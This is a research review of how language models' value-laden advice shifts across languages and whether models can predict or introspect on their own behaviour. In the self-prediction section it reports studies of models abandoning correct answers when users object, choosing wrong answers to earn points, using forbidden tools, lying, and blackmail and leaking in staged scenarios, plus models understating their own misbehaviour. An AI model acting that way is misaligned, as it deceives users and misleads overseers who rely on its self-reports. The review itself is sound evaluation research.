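Some of the difference between a model's answers in different languages comes from the translations, which rarely ask exactly the same thing. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) gives an example from a World Values Survey question on whether casual sex is justifiable. The German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal, marital relationship. The Arabic wording makes marriage the standard,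 though the English question doesn't mention it.

A model's judgement can also change when the translation is close. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) describes wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model sided with the parents when given the story in Chinese but not in English. The paper found that equality mattered more in English and loyalty more in Chinese. If someone asked this model in English how it judges such parents, its answer could accurately describe its English replies but not its Chinese ones.

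English especially influences models because most of their training text is in English. Models probably also learn much of what they know about other cultures from outsiders writing in English. When a model describes itself in English, it may therefore draw on what English speakers say about AI and on what they imagine an Arabic speaker would want to hear.

### An audit that separates language from country

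A message in Hindi suggests that the user is Indian, so a model that changes its advice could be responding to the language or to the country it infers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated the two effects. The April 2026 audit tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. In another, a husband expects his wife to give up her career.

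The dilemmas came from imagined users in ten countries. They were in English or machine-translated, and they appeared with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average ratings for the four conditions were as follows.

| Language of the prompt | Country named? | Average score |
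|---|---|---|
| English | No | 4.23 |
| User's own language | No | 3.94 |
| User's own language | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

The last two rows differ only in language, and their averages are nearly equal because the models' scores moved in different directions. Claude's advice scored 0.144 points lower (more collectivist) in the user's own language than in English. Gemini's scored 0.139 points higher, and GPT-5.4's scored 0.094 points higher, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4's shift was not much smaller than Gemini's, although Jeripity Venkata calls GPT-5.4 "language-agnostic". The evidence for the other two shifts is also fairly weak (*p* = 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini), given that the audit ran the same test three times.

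The judges add to the uncertainty. Their ratings correlated at only 0.575, and they may rate advice in Hindi slightly differently from the same advice in English. A constant bias could produce shifts this small, but it would move every model's ratings in the same direction, so it can't explain why Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions.

Naming the country had a larger effect than changing only the language. It lowered scores by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with 0.32 to 0.75 for the language change. Both ranges are relative to the English prompt without a country, which had only ten replies per model, and the judges believed those replies were for an American.

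The audit used English as Nigeria's local language, so the Nigerian prompts that named no country were identical to the American ones. Their replies averaged 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the American prompts, so telling the judges about a different country evidently made little difference here. When the user mentioned Nigeria and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the average fell to 3.77.

Pourdavood found that a sentence about the user's country hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's advice. This may be compatible with the audit's result, because his graders rated which position the advice took on a survey question, while the audit's judges rated how individualist the whole reply was. A reply to a Nigerian user could say more about parents and still recommend the same thing.

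The audit also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people in the users' countries, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. These figures are much less reliable than the comparison between conditions. Jeripity Venkata calculated them by matching each dilemma to one WVS question and rescaling the national averages. India's average on women's careers is given as exactly 1.00, the bottom of the scale, which would require every Indian respondent to give the same extreme answer. Elsewhere the paper gives the same average as 2.08. The audit used only ten dilemmas, so its results for single topics such as marriage are also only suggestive.

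### Authoritarian leaders in English and Mandarin

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on three political tasks in English and Mandarin. One was the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire whose 30 statements measure authoritarian attitudes. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, four of them significantly. On a six-point scale, Llama 4 Maverick's agreement that an insult to "our honor" should always be punished was 1.33 in English and 3.00 in Mandarin.

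The models also answered 39 questions about each of the current leaders of 197 countries, and their answers gave each leader a score from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders more favourably than authoritarian ones. In Mandarin, the gap narrowed for six models, including DeepSeek V3, for which it fell from 0.18 to 0.05. It widened slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta.

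Some of this may only show that models answer more positively in Mandarin. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) notes that models' survey answers, like people's, are biased towards agreement, and that agreeing with an item on the F-scale counts as authoritarian. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, but six of them also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin.

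In the third task, the models named role models for 222 nationalities. Authoritarian political figures made up about 14% of the names in English and 19% in Mandarin. A bias towards agreement can't explain this difference. The lists included Bashar al-Assad, so the models may have interpreted "role model" as an important person, but that wouldn't explain why the share was higher in Mandarin.

Such differences don't appear on every subject. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's dimensions and found no significant difference between English and Chinese in most cases. A model's report that its answers depend on the language would therefore be right about only some topics.

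### Prompt language against an explicit perspective

A model's answers can change with the language without becoming more like those of the people who speak it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested this with ten models from 2024 or earlier, 11 countries and 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey. Some prompts were in the country's main language and asked only for a human perspective. Others asked for the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person, in Turkish or in English. The table shows, as average correlations, how well the differences between countries in the models' answers matched those between real respondents.

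| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, general human perspective | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, national perspective | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, national perspective | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but mostly not in the direction that human answers differ. English did not outperform the local language on every measure. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared the model's whole pattern of WVS answers with each country's, prompts that specified a national perspective scored about the same in English (0.55) and the local language (0.57).

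Neither method removed the default. The answers usually remained closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, whatever country the prompt named. Naming a perspective can also produce a caricature. For example, Llama began several answers with "Comrade" when answering as a Russian.

### A model that writes no text

A chat model that answers in Arabic chooses each word partly based on the Arabic words it has already written, so its answers might change only because it writes in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested JEV, whose answers can't change for this reason because it doesn't write anything. JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, reads a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each.

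Asseri and Asseri gave it Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic, with 12 pairs of personas that differed only in being Saudi or American. They calculated how much of the published difference between the two countries JEV reproduced:

share = (**d** · **h**) / |**h**|²

Here **d** lists the differences between JEV's Saudi and American personas on Hofstede's six dimensions, and **h** lists the published differences. The share is 100% if JEV's answers differ as much in the direction of **h** as the published scores do.

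It was 87% in English and 62% in Arabic. Despite movement in the right direction, the full profile was still inaccurate. In both languages, JEV's differences missed the published ones by about 60% of their overall size, mainly because it reversed the order of the countries on long-term orientation.

The researchers then paired English persona descriptions with Arabic questions, and Arabic descriptions with English questions. Arabic questions lowered the share by 29.5 percentage points, while Arabic descriptions lowered it by only 3.9. In English, the Saudi personas agreed more than the American ones that nobody should break an organization's rules, but in Arabic the two answered almost alike. Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so its wording, rather than the language itself, may explain these results.

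Asking the questions in Arabic also did not make JEV answer like a Saudi by default. On a scale from 0 (its answers with American personas) to 1 (its answers with Saudi personas), its answers without a persona were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

### Can a model say how it would answer in another language?

Searches of research papers up to November 2026 found no direct test of whether a model can say in one language how it would answer a question about values in another. The closest study, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), used 600 questions from an online forum on interpersonal problems. It compared advice eight models wrote in 12 languages with advice they wrote in English as a "native speaker" of each language.

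For each question, the models also chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. They chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in ordinary English and 28.8% in the other languages. As imaginary native speakers they chose it in 32.3%, which is only about a third of the way from the first figure to the second:

(34.1 − 32.3) / (34.1 − 28.8) = 0.34

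Languages with more confrontation in the real replies did often have more in the imitations too. But a model might be bad at imitating a Korean person and still be good at predicting its own replies in Korean, which nobody asked it to do.

Models have some trouble describing their abilities in other languages. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, asked five models in English which languages they supported, using 20 different wordings. Llama 4 Maverick's list ranged from one language to 183. When the researchers asked for a sentence in each language, they confirmed 134 in at least one run, but only English in all 20. Models' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8. Both studies concern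 how well models judge their abilities, so models could be better or worse at describing their values.

### A design for the missing test

English and Arabic would be a good pair to start with, because models can behave very differently in them. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a GPT model agreed in 160 of 353 replies in Arabic and 63 in English. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) used a model to rate how appropriate replies were for Arab culture, from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 when prompted in Arabic and 3.26 in English.

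The test could use the care-home question. Researchers ask model A in English: "If 100 users asked you this in Arabic without naming a country, how many of your replies would mention family duty?" They then send the question 100 times in Arabic, each time in a new conversation, and Arabic speakers count the replies that mention family duty. In this invented example, the count is 40 in Arabic and 5 when the same test is run in English.

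| Source of the prediction for model A in Arabic | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A's measured count in English | 5 | 35 |
| Model A, asked about itself | 30 | 10 |
| Model A, asked about capable AI agents in general | 28 | 12 |
| Model B, asked about model A | 33 | 7 |

Model A's prediction is far better than assuming that its Arabic replies resemble its English ones. It is also slightly better than its answer about AI agents in general. But model B does better still:

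self-advantage = B's error − A's error = 7 − 10 = −3

Neither model needs privileged access here, since both could have reasoned that advice in Arabic mentions family more often. A real test would average this difference over many questions and several models. The comparison would be stricter if model B first learned from examples of model A's behaviour, as *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict another.

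Gemini 2.5 Flash would be a good model to test because, in Jeripity Venkata's audit, it gave more individualist advice in users' own languages, the opposite of what a stereotype would predict. A correct prediction from Gemini alone would be much stronger evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers would first have to confirm the shift with more dilemmas and human raters.

They should also use at least two Arabic translations, since a model can't be expected to predict the effect of one translator's choices. They should ask for the prediction in Arabic as well as in English. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) sets a precedent by separately varying the languages of the question, the answer and the model's check of that answer. If model A predicted 30 in English and 41 in Arabic, it would have usable information about its Arabic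 replies that an auditor working only in English would miss.

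## Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour

Asking a model to predict how often it will do something is the strictest current test of self-knowledge, because anyone can compare the prediction with a count. The main experiments of this kind concern other behaviour, such as giving in to users or discriminating between applicants, so applying them to cultural defaults takes some judgement.

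### How to score a prediction

Suppose researchers choose four topics, ask a model 100 questions about each, and count the replies that mention family duty. In separate conversations, they ask the model to predict each count. All the figures here are invented.

| Subject | Replies that mention family duty | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing an inheritance | 60 | 70 |
| Planning a wedding | 40 | 50 |
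| A care home for a parent | 5 | 30 |
| A job abroad | 15 | 10 |

The usual score is the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.88 here. A correlation ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, so a separate score captures that error:

signed bias = average of (prediction − measured count) = (10 + 10 + 25 − 5) / 4 = 10

On average, the model overstates how often it mentions duty by 10 replies in 100.

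The model's predictions could correlate at 0.88 with its behaviour even if they only described a typical assistant. Suppose that other assistants mention duty in 70, 50, 30 and 10 replies on average, exactly as the model predicted for itself. The model differs from them in hardly ever mentioning duty in the care-home case, and its prediction is worst there. The generic-agent control, which asks about "capable AI agents in general", would reveal this. If the model gave the same four numbers, they would also correlate at 0.88 with its behaviour, and asking the model about itself would have added nothing.

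The measured counts also vary by chance, especially when they come from few replies. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve on average. As with the ratings in Contreras's study, this ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which is the expected correlation between two separate measurements of the same rates.

### Nine evaluations and twelve models

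Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used all of these measures in an unusually large experiment. Their nine evaluations cover:

- discrimination between applicants
- accuracy on knowledge questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a customer
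- handing that customer over to a human
- blackmail, leaking and similar acts in staged office scenarios

The twelve entries cover nine models. Six are small or medium-sized, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each have two entries because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for example, the conditions are school subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates, varying what the models were shown and whom the question was about. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates for all nine evaluations and for the discrimination test alone.

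| What the predictor sees | Whom the question is about | All evaluations | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, with Claude Sonnet 4 answering | 0.28 | −0.04 |
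| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | Nobody: there is no question | 0.53 | 0.31 |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). This was partly because every model predicted that it would never use a forbidden tool in any condition, and a constant prediction scores zero. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the models were asked which of two situations would make the behaviour more likely, which they could answer without admitting to bad behaviour. Direct questions therefore miss some of what the models can predict.

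Reluctance to give sensitive answers doesn't fully explain the mismatch between models' predictions and their behaviour. On four evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar also used list experiments, a method from survey research. The model gives only the number of actions on a list that it would take, not which ones, and the researchers infer its answer about a sensitive action by comparing the counts for lists with and without that action. The inferred answers had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour.

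Seeing the exact test items helped much more, but it helped just as much when the models were asked about AI agents in general rather than about themselves. The difference between the two correlations was −0.03 (95% CI −0.10 to 0.03), so being asked about themselves helped the models very little at best. Even when the models saw the items, the typical prediction reached only 27% of its noise ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4 also made better use of a model's past record than the model itself did.

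The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is. It comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out individual errors. It is fairer to compare each model's answers separately with its own behaviour and with that of each other model. The correlation was 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for other models' behaviour.

This comparison also answers the objection to the generic-agent control that a model may work out its own response to a test item and report that, whoever the question is about. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this in early data on knowledge questions. When a model predicted another named model's scores, its predictions fitted its own scores (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Equal results for "you" and for "AI agents in general" could therefore mean that both answers contain information about the model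 itself. If so, the answers should fit the model's own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, but in the final test data the fit was barely better.

### A flattering shift, and no clear gain from scale

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general changed their predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves (−0.15, 95% CI −0.19 to −0.11). When they could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On knowledge questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results.

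When asked about choosing a wrong answer that scores higher, models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general, and those answers were also more accurate. They understated their own average rate by only 2 points, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Asking the generic question removes much of the tendency to understate, but the typical error across all evaluations was about the same size for both questions (0.25 and 0.27).

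The three larger models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Across the twelve entries, higher scores on knowledge questions were associated with more accurate self-reports (*r* = 0.48), but this could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12). Blandfort and Pawar tested the models between June and August 2026, so the question remains open for the stronger models released since.

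### How much this says about cultural defaults

The discrimination test is the one most closely related to culture. It uses 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone should get a loan, a job or parole, and varies the applicant's age, race and gender. For each group and topic, it measures how much more or less often the model answers yes than it does for a 40-year-old white man. Like a cultural default, this slant is unstated in the model's answers and shows up only when many of them are compared.

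Direct self-reports on this test predicted behaviour slightly worse than chance (−0.11). When shown the exact decisions, models did moderately well, but equally well whether asked about themselves or about AI agents in general. Their answers also showed no flattering shift, perhaps because the question is about a difference between two groups and neither direction obviously looks better. These results cover only seven of the twelve entries because the other five did not discriminate consistently enough to be measured reliably.

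Before concluding that models lack self-knowledge, one has to know whether there was anything particular to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this from how well other models' average behaviour predicts a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average / noise ceiling)²

The share of each model's pattern that was specific to that model was only about 0.04 for knowledge questions, since models find the same subjects hard. For discrimination it was 0.76, yet the models' self-reports still did not capture this model-specific part. The estimate depends on which models are compared, and some of the model-specific part may be impossible for a model to report.

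Cultural defaults probably lie between these two cases. Nearly all the models in the survey studies leaned towards self-expression values, so the share would be small there. It should be larger where models differ, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly more individualist in users' own languages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly less. If Blandfort and Pawar's results carry over, models will fail to predict their own behaviour where it differs from that of other models.

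A model's cultural defaults should be harder for it to predict than its discrimination. An applicant's race is written in the prompt, while the care-home question contains no similar cue to what might sway the answer. However, admitting to a Western slant carries much less stigma than admitting to blackmail, so models may give more varied and informative answers about it.

### When models do predict themselves better than others can

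Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) came to a more positive conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. In one of their four tasks, a model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts, without writing any reasoning, which of two options it would choose after reasoning in writing. In another, it predicts a particular word in its own reply. On average, models predicted their own answers better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021).

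This conflicts less with Blandfort and Pawar's result than it seems to, because a model that is shown the dilemma can predict its choice by starting to solve it. A second copy of the same model will tend to solve it the same way. Naphade and colleagues checked for this by also asking for an immediate answer. GPT-5.2's prediction was closer to its reasoned choice than its immediate answer was, so the prediction was more than a first reaction. However, they suggest that asking a model for a prediction makes it consider the dilemma more broadly, which would improve the answer without any knowledge of how the model usually decides.

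Blandfort and Pawar also showed models single items but found almost no advantage, which remains in some tension with Naphade and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that Blandfort and Pawar averaged the predictions over many items, which removes the quirks of individual prompts. Another is that Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to respond differently from one another, which leaves more room for self-prediction to show an advantage.

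Models don't always predict themselves better than other models do on single prompts either. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test by Song and others in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than other models' judgements did. The temperature example from Comșa and Shanahan has not held up well as a case of introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes tests where models generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Another model that read the same text could guess the temperature equally well.

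### Answering as if one had not seen something

A user from Cairo might ask whether the advice would have been different if she hadn't mentioned Egypt. To answer, the model has to predict how it would have replied without that detail, even though it has already read it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this ability with race and gender.

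One study used 65 adapted yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, each written for men and women of four racial groups, for a total of 520 prompts. A blinded version of each decision left out race and gender and called the person "they". The study compared a model's answers to the 520 prompts with the answers a fresh copy of the model gave to the blinded versions.

Instead of counting answers, they measured how strongly the model favoured "yes":

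strength of yes = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

A strength of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of "yes", and a strength of 1.34 to a 79% chance. The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and its blinded copy's answer.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
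| Answer as you would if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of the blinded copy. Asking the models directly to answer as if they did not know the information produced the largest errors in both and made them much more likely to say yes. The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups, so a model can treat groups more equally and still be wrong about what it would have decided without the information. It may be acting out its idea of an unbiased decision-maker, though Christian and Mazor did not test that explanation.

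Large distances on this scale don't always mean different decisions. A change in strength from 5 to 9 raises the chance of "yes" only from 99.3% to 99.99%. Replacing "he" or "she" with "they" can also shift an answer a little by itself. Neither point explains why the distance grew when the model received an instruction, because the blinded answers stayed the same. Both models are now old.

Christian and Mazor's successful remedy was to give the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases. It never explicitly mentioned either in the new prompt, though it sometimes used gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, the models mostly adopted it.

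This remedy only partly works for cultural defaults. A copy that hasn't seen the word "Egypt" can show how much the word changed the advice, but it starts from the same default as the original. To expose that default, the model would have to ask several copies the same question, telling each that the user is in a different country, such as South Korea, Egypt or Denmark, and compare their replies with the one it gives when no country is named. A report based on this comparison could be accurate without introspection, since an outside auditor with access to the model could make the same comparison.

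### Looking for self-knowledge inside the network

All of these tests use only what a model writes. Researchers can also change a model's internal processing and see whether its reports change too. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) altered these activations directly, a method called concept injection.

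Lindsey found the activation pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for many other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation. He told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. The text contained no clue to the word, so a correct answer had to depend on the model's internal state.

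At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also found that the injected patterns did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they don't simply make a model say yes to everything.

Lindsey sets four requirements for a model's report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through words the model has already written. It must also rest on an internal representation of the state, rather than merely put the state into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet the last requirement. He also warns that a model may invent the details it adds, such as that the thought feels too intense.

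Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model to explain its own advice. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model evidently drew on its earlier internal state when it claimed the word, but the reason it gave was false. Similarly, a model could correctly recognize its care-home advice as its own and give a wrong account of why it left out family duty.

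### What the injection reports are about

Later work suggests that models can detect an injected concept but often can't identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. These models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify what it was, and often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found an extreme case among models that process images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of injected concepts with no false alarms, but named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials.

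*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some components in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later components, called gates, that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found gates, along with components that influence where in a text a model says the disturbance occurred.

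Post-training seems to both create this ability and partly suppress it. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training teaches models not to claim certain things about themselves, so a model's "no" may be partly a trained habit.

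Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether these reports concern the model's internal state at all. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh et al. therefore added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too.

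That alone would be a weak objection, because the models could only report an injection or say that nothing unusual had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, and they do not claim that models cannot introspect.

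The researchers also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. In one experiment, the sentences described actions such as telling a baby "I love you" or "I hate you". Simple classifiers that saw only the words, and none of the model's later processing, predicted the labels as well as the model did. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always guessed the more common label. A model may similarly predict how it will respond to a question about ageing parents by recognizing what kind of question it is.

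### A present state and a tendency across thousands of conversations

Even if the injection results hold up fully, they concern something the model can pick up while it is answering. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model could in principle report a feature of its next reply, because that feature is already present in the activations that produce the reply. In their account, how often the model mentions family duty across thousands of conversations is not present in any one of them. That frequency depends on the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and on all the prompts it might receive. This would also explain why their attempts to finetune models on the models' own records taught only narrow predictions. They offer this as an interpretation and did not look inside any model.

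A mechanism that reacts to disturbances is also poorly suited to detecting cultural defaults. If a researcher injected the concept of family duty while Claude was writing its care-home advice, Claude might well notice, since Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns, a category that included "tradition". But Claude normally leaves family duty out, so the omission would not seem unusual. Models also mostly fail to report real disturbances unless the prompt mentions them. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the injection.

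Some evidence suggests that a model can store a tendency in a form it can report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. They never trained the model to describe these preferences. Its choices soon followed them, but the weights it reported for noise, price and so on correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. With more training on choices alone, the correlation rose to 0.83.

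They then measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns were more alike in models with accurate reports (a similarity of 0.34) than in models with inaccurate ones (0.08), which suggests that the accurate reports drew on the same information as the choices. So models can sometimes report a tendency that covers many decisions. But each of these preferences was a set of five numbers attached to a name, and individualism in advice about marriage, illness and work has no such label.

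Outsiders who can inspect a model's activations also find it hard to predict the model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the function's parameters. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that translate activations into readable descriptions did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

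Studying cultural defaults requires knowing what caused a model's answer. A tool might show that concepts such as autonomy and family are both active while a model writes about a care home, without showing which of them shaped the advice. Blandfort and Pawar propose a more direct experiment, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict a model's own behaviour rates from its activations. If the classifier predicted these rates accurately where the model's statements did not, the activations would contain information that the model wasn't reporting. Given Singh and colleagues' results, the classifier would also have to outperform one that uses only the words of the question.

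## Whether models state their assumptions in ordinary answers

The daughter who asks about a care home learns what the advice assumes only if the advice mentions it. To study whether models disclose their assumptions unprompted, researchers have to look at answers to questions that don't ask about bias.

### Questions that depend on the country

The easiest assumption to check is where the user lives. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, includes questions such as which mobile carriers are reliable. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, first answered these questions without any information about the user. Their answers suited the user's country in only 8% to 11% of cases, compared with over 99% when they were told the country. The low figure is not a fault in itself, since the models had no way to know the country,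 but most answers assumed a Western one instead of pointing out that the country was missing or asking for it.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the best law school "in the country". The model had access to an earlier conversation that pointed to Canada, but it named Harvard, Yale and Stanford. The quoted reply states the assumption that "best" means prestige and national reputation, but not the assumption that "the country" is the United States. An answer that disclosed both might read: "If you mean prestige and you are in the United States, the best are Harvard, Yale and Stanford. If you are in Canada, Toronto and McGill are good places to start." This invented answer is only slightly longer, and a Canadian could use it.

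Okite and colleagues don't count how many answers acknowledged that the user's country was unstated. The language model that judged the answers only picked the country each one seemed most tailored to, so it would have grouped an answer that began "assuming you are in the United States" with one that made the same assumption without stating it.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, come closer to a count. They gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies used. The table shows the results for English prompts. The remaining replies mostly used the rules of one other country.

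| Instruction | Where the models were built | American rules only | Several countries compared | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | United States | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| None | China | 16% | 61% | 13% |
| Give only one answer | United States | 70% | 1% | 8% |
| Give only one answer | China | 81% | 0% | 9% |

Without instructions, about 70% of the replies did not settle on one country, which is much better than Okite and colleagues' results suggest. The prompts may explain some of the difference. "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" invites an overview, like an encyclopedia heading, while someone who asks for a mobile carrier wants a name. When the models had to give one answer, they mostly chose American rules. In Chinese, when they settled on a single country, they mostly chose China's rules.

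A milder instruction to answer "directly and concisely" did not make the models commit to one country more often in English, but the Chinese-built models switched from comparing countries to making general statements. With a general statement about unemployment insurance, the user gets an answer that isn't tied to one country, without any indication that the country matters.

Open answers can also be slanted. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers vary by place, in 12 languages. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, although it matched the local answer only 26% of the time. In some of these replies, the model did not state which country it was assuming. When asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model wrote only "911", which works in Mexico but is not the number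 in Spain.

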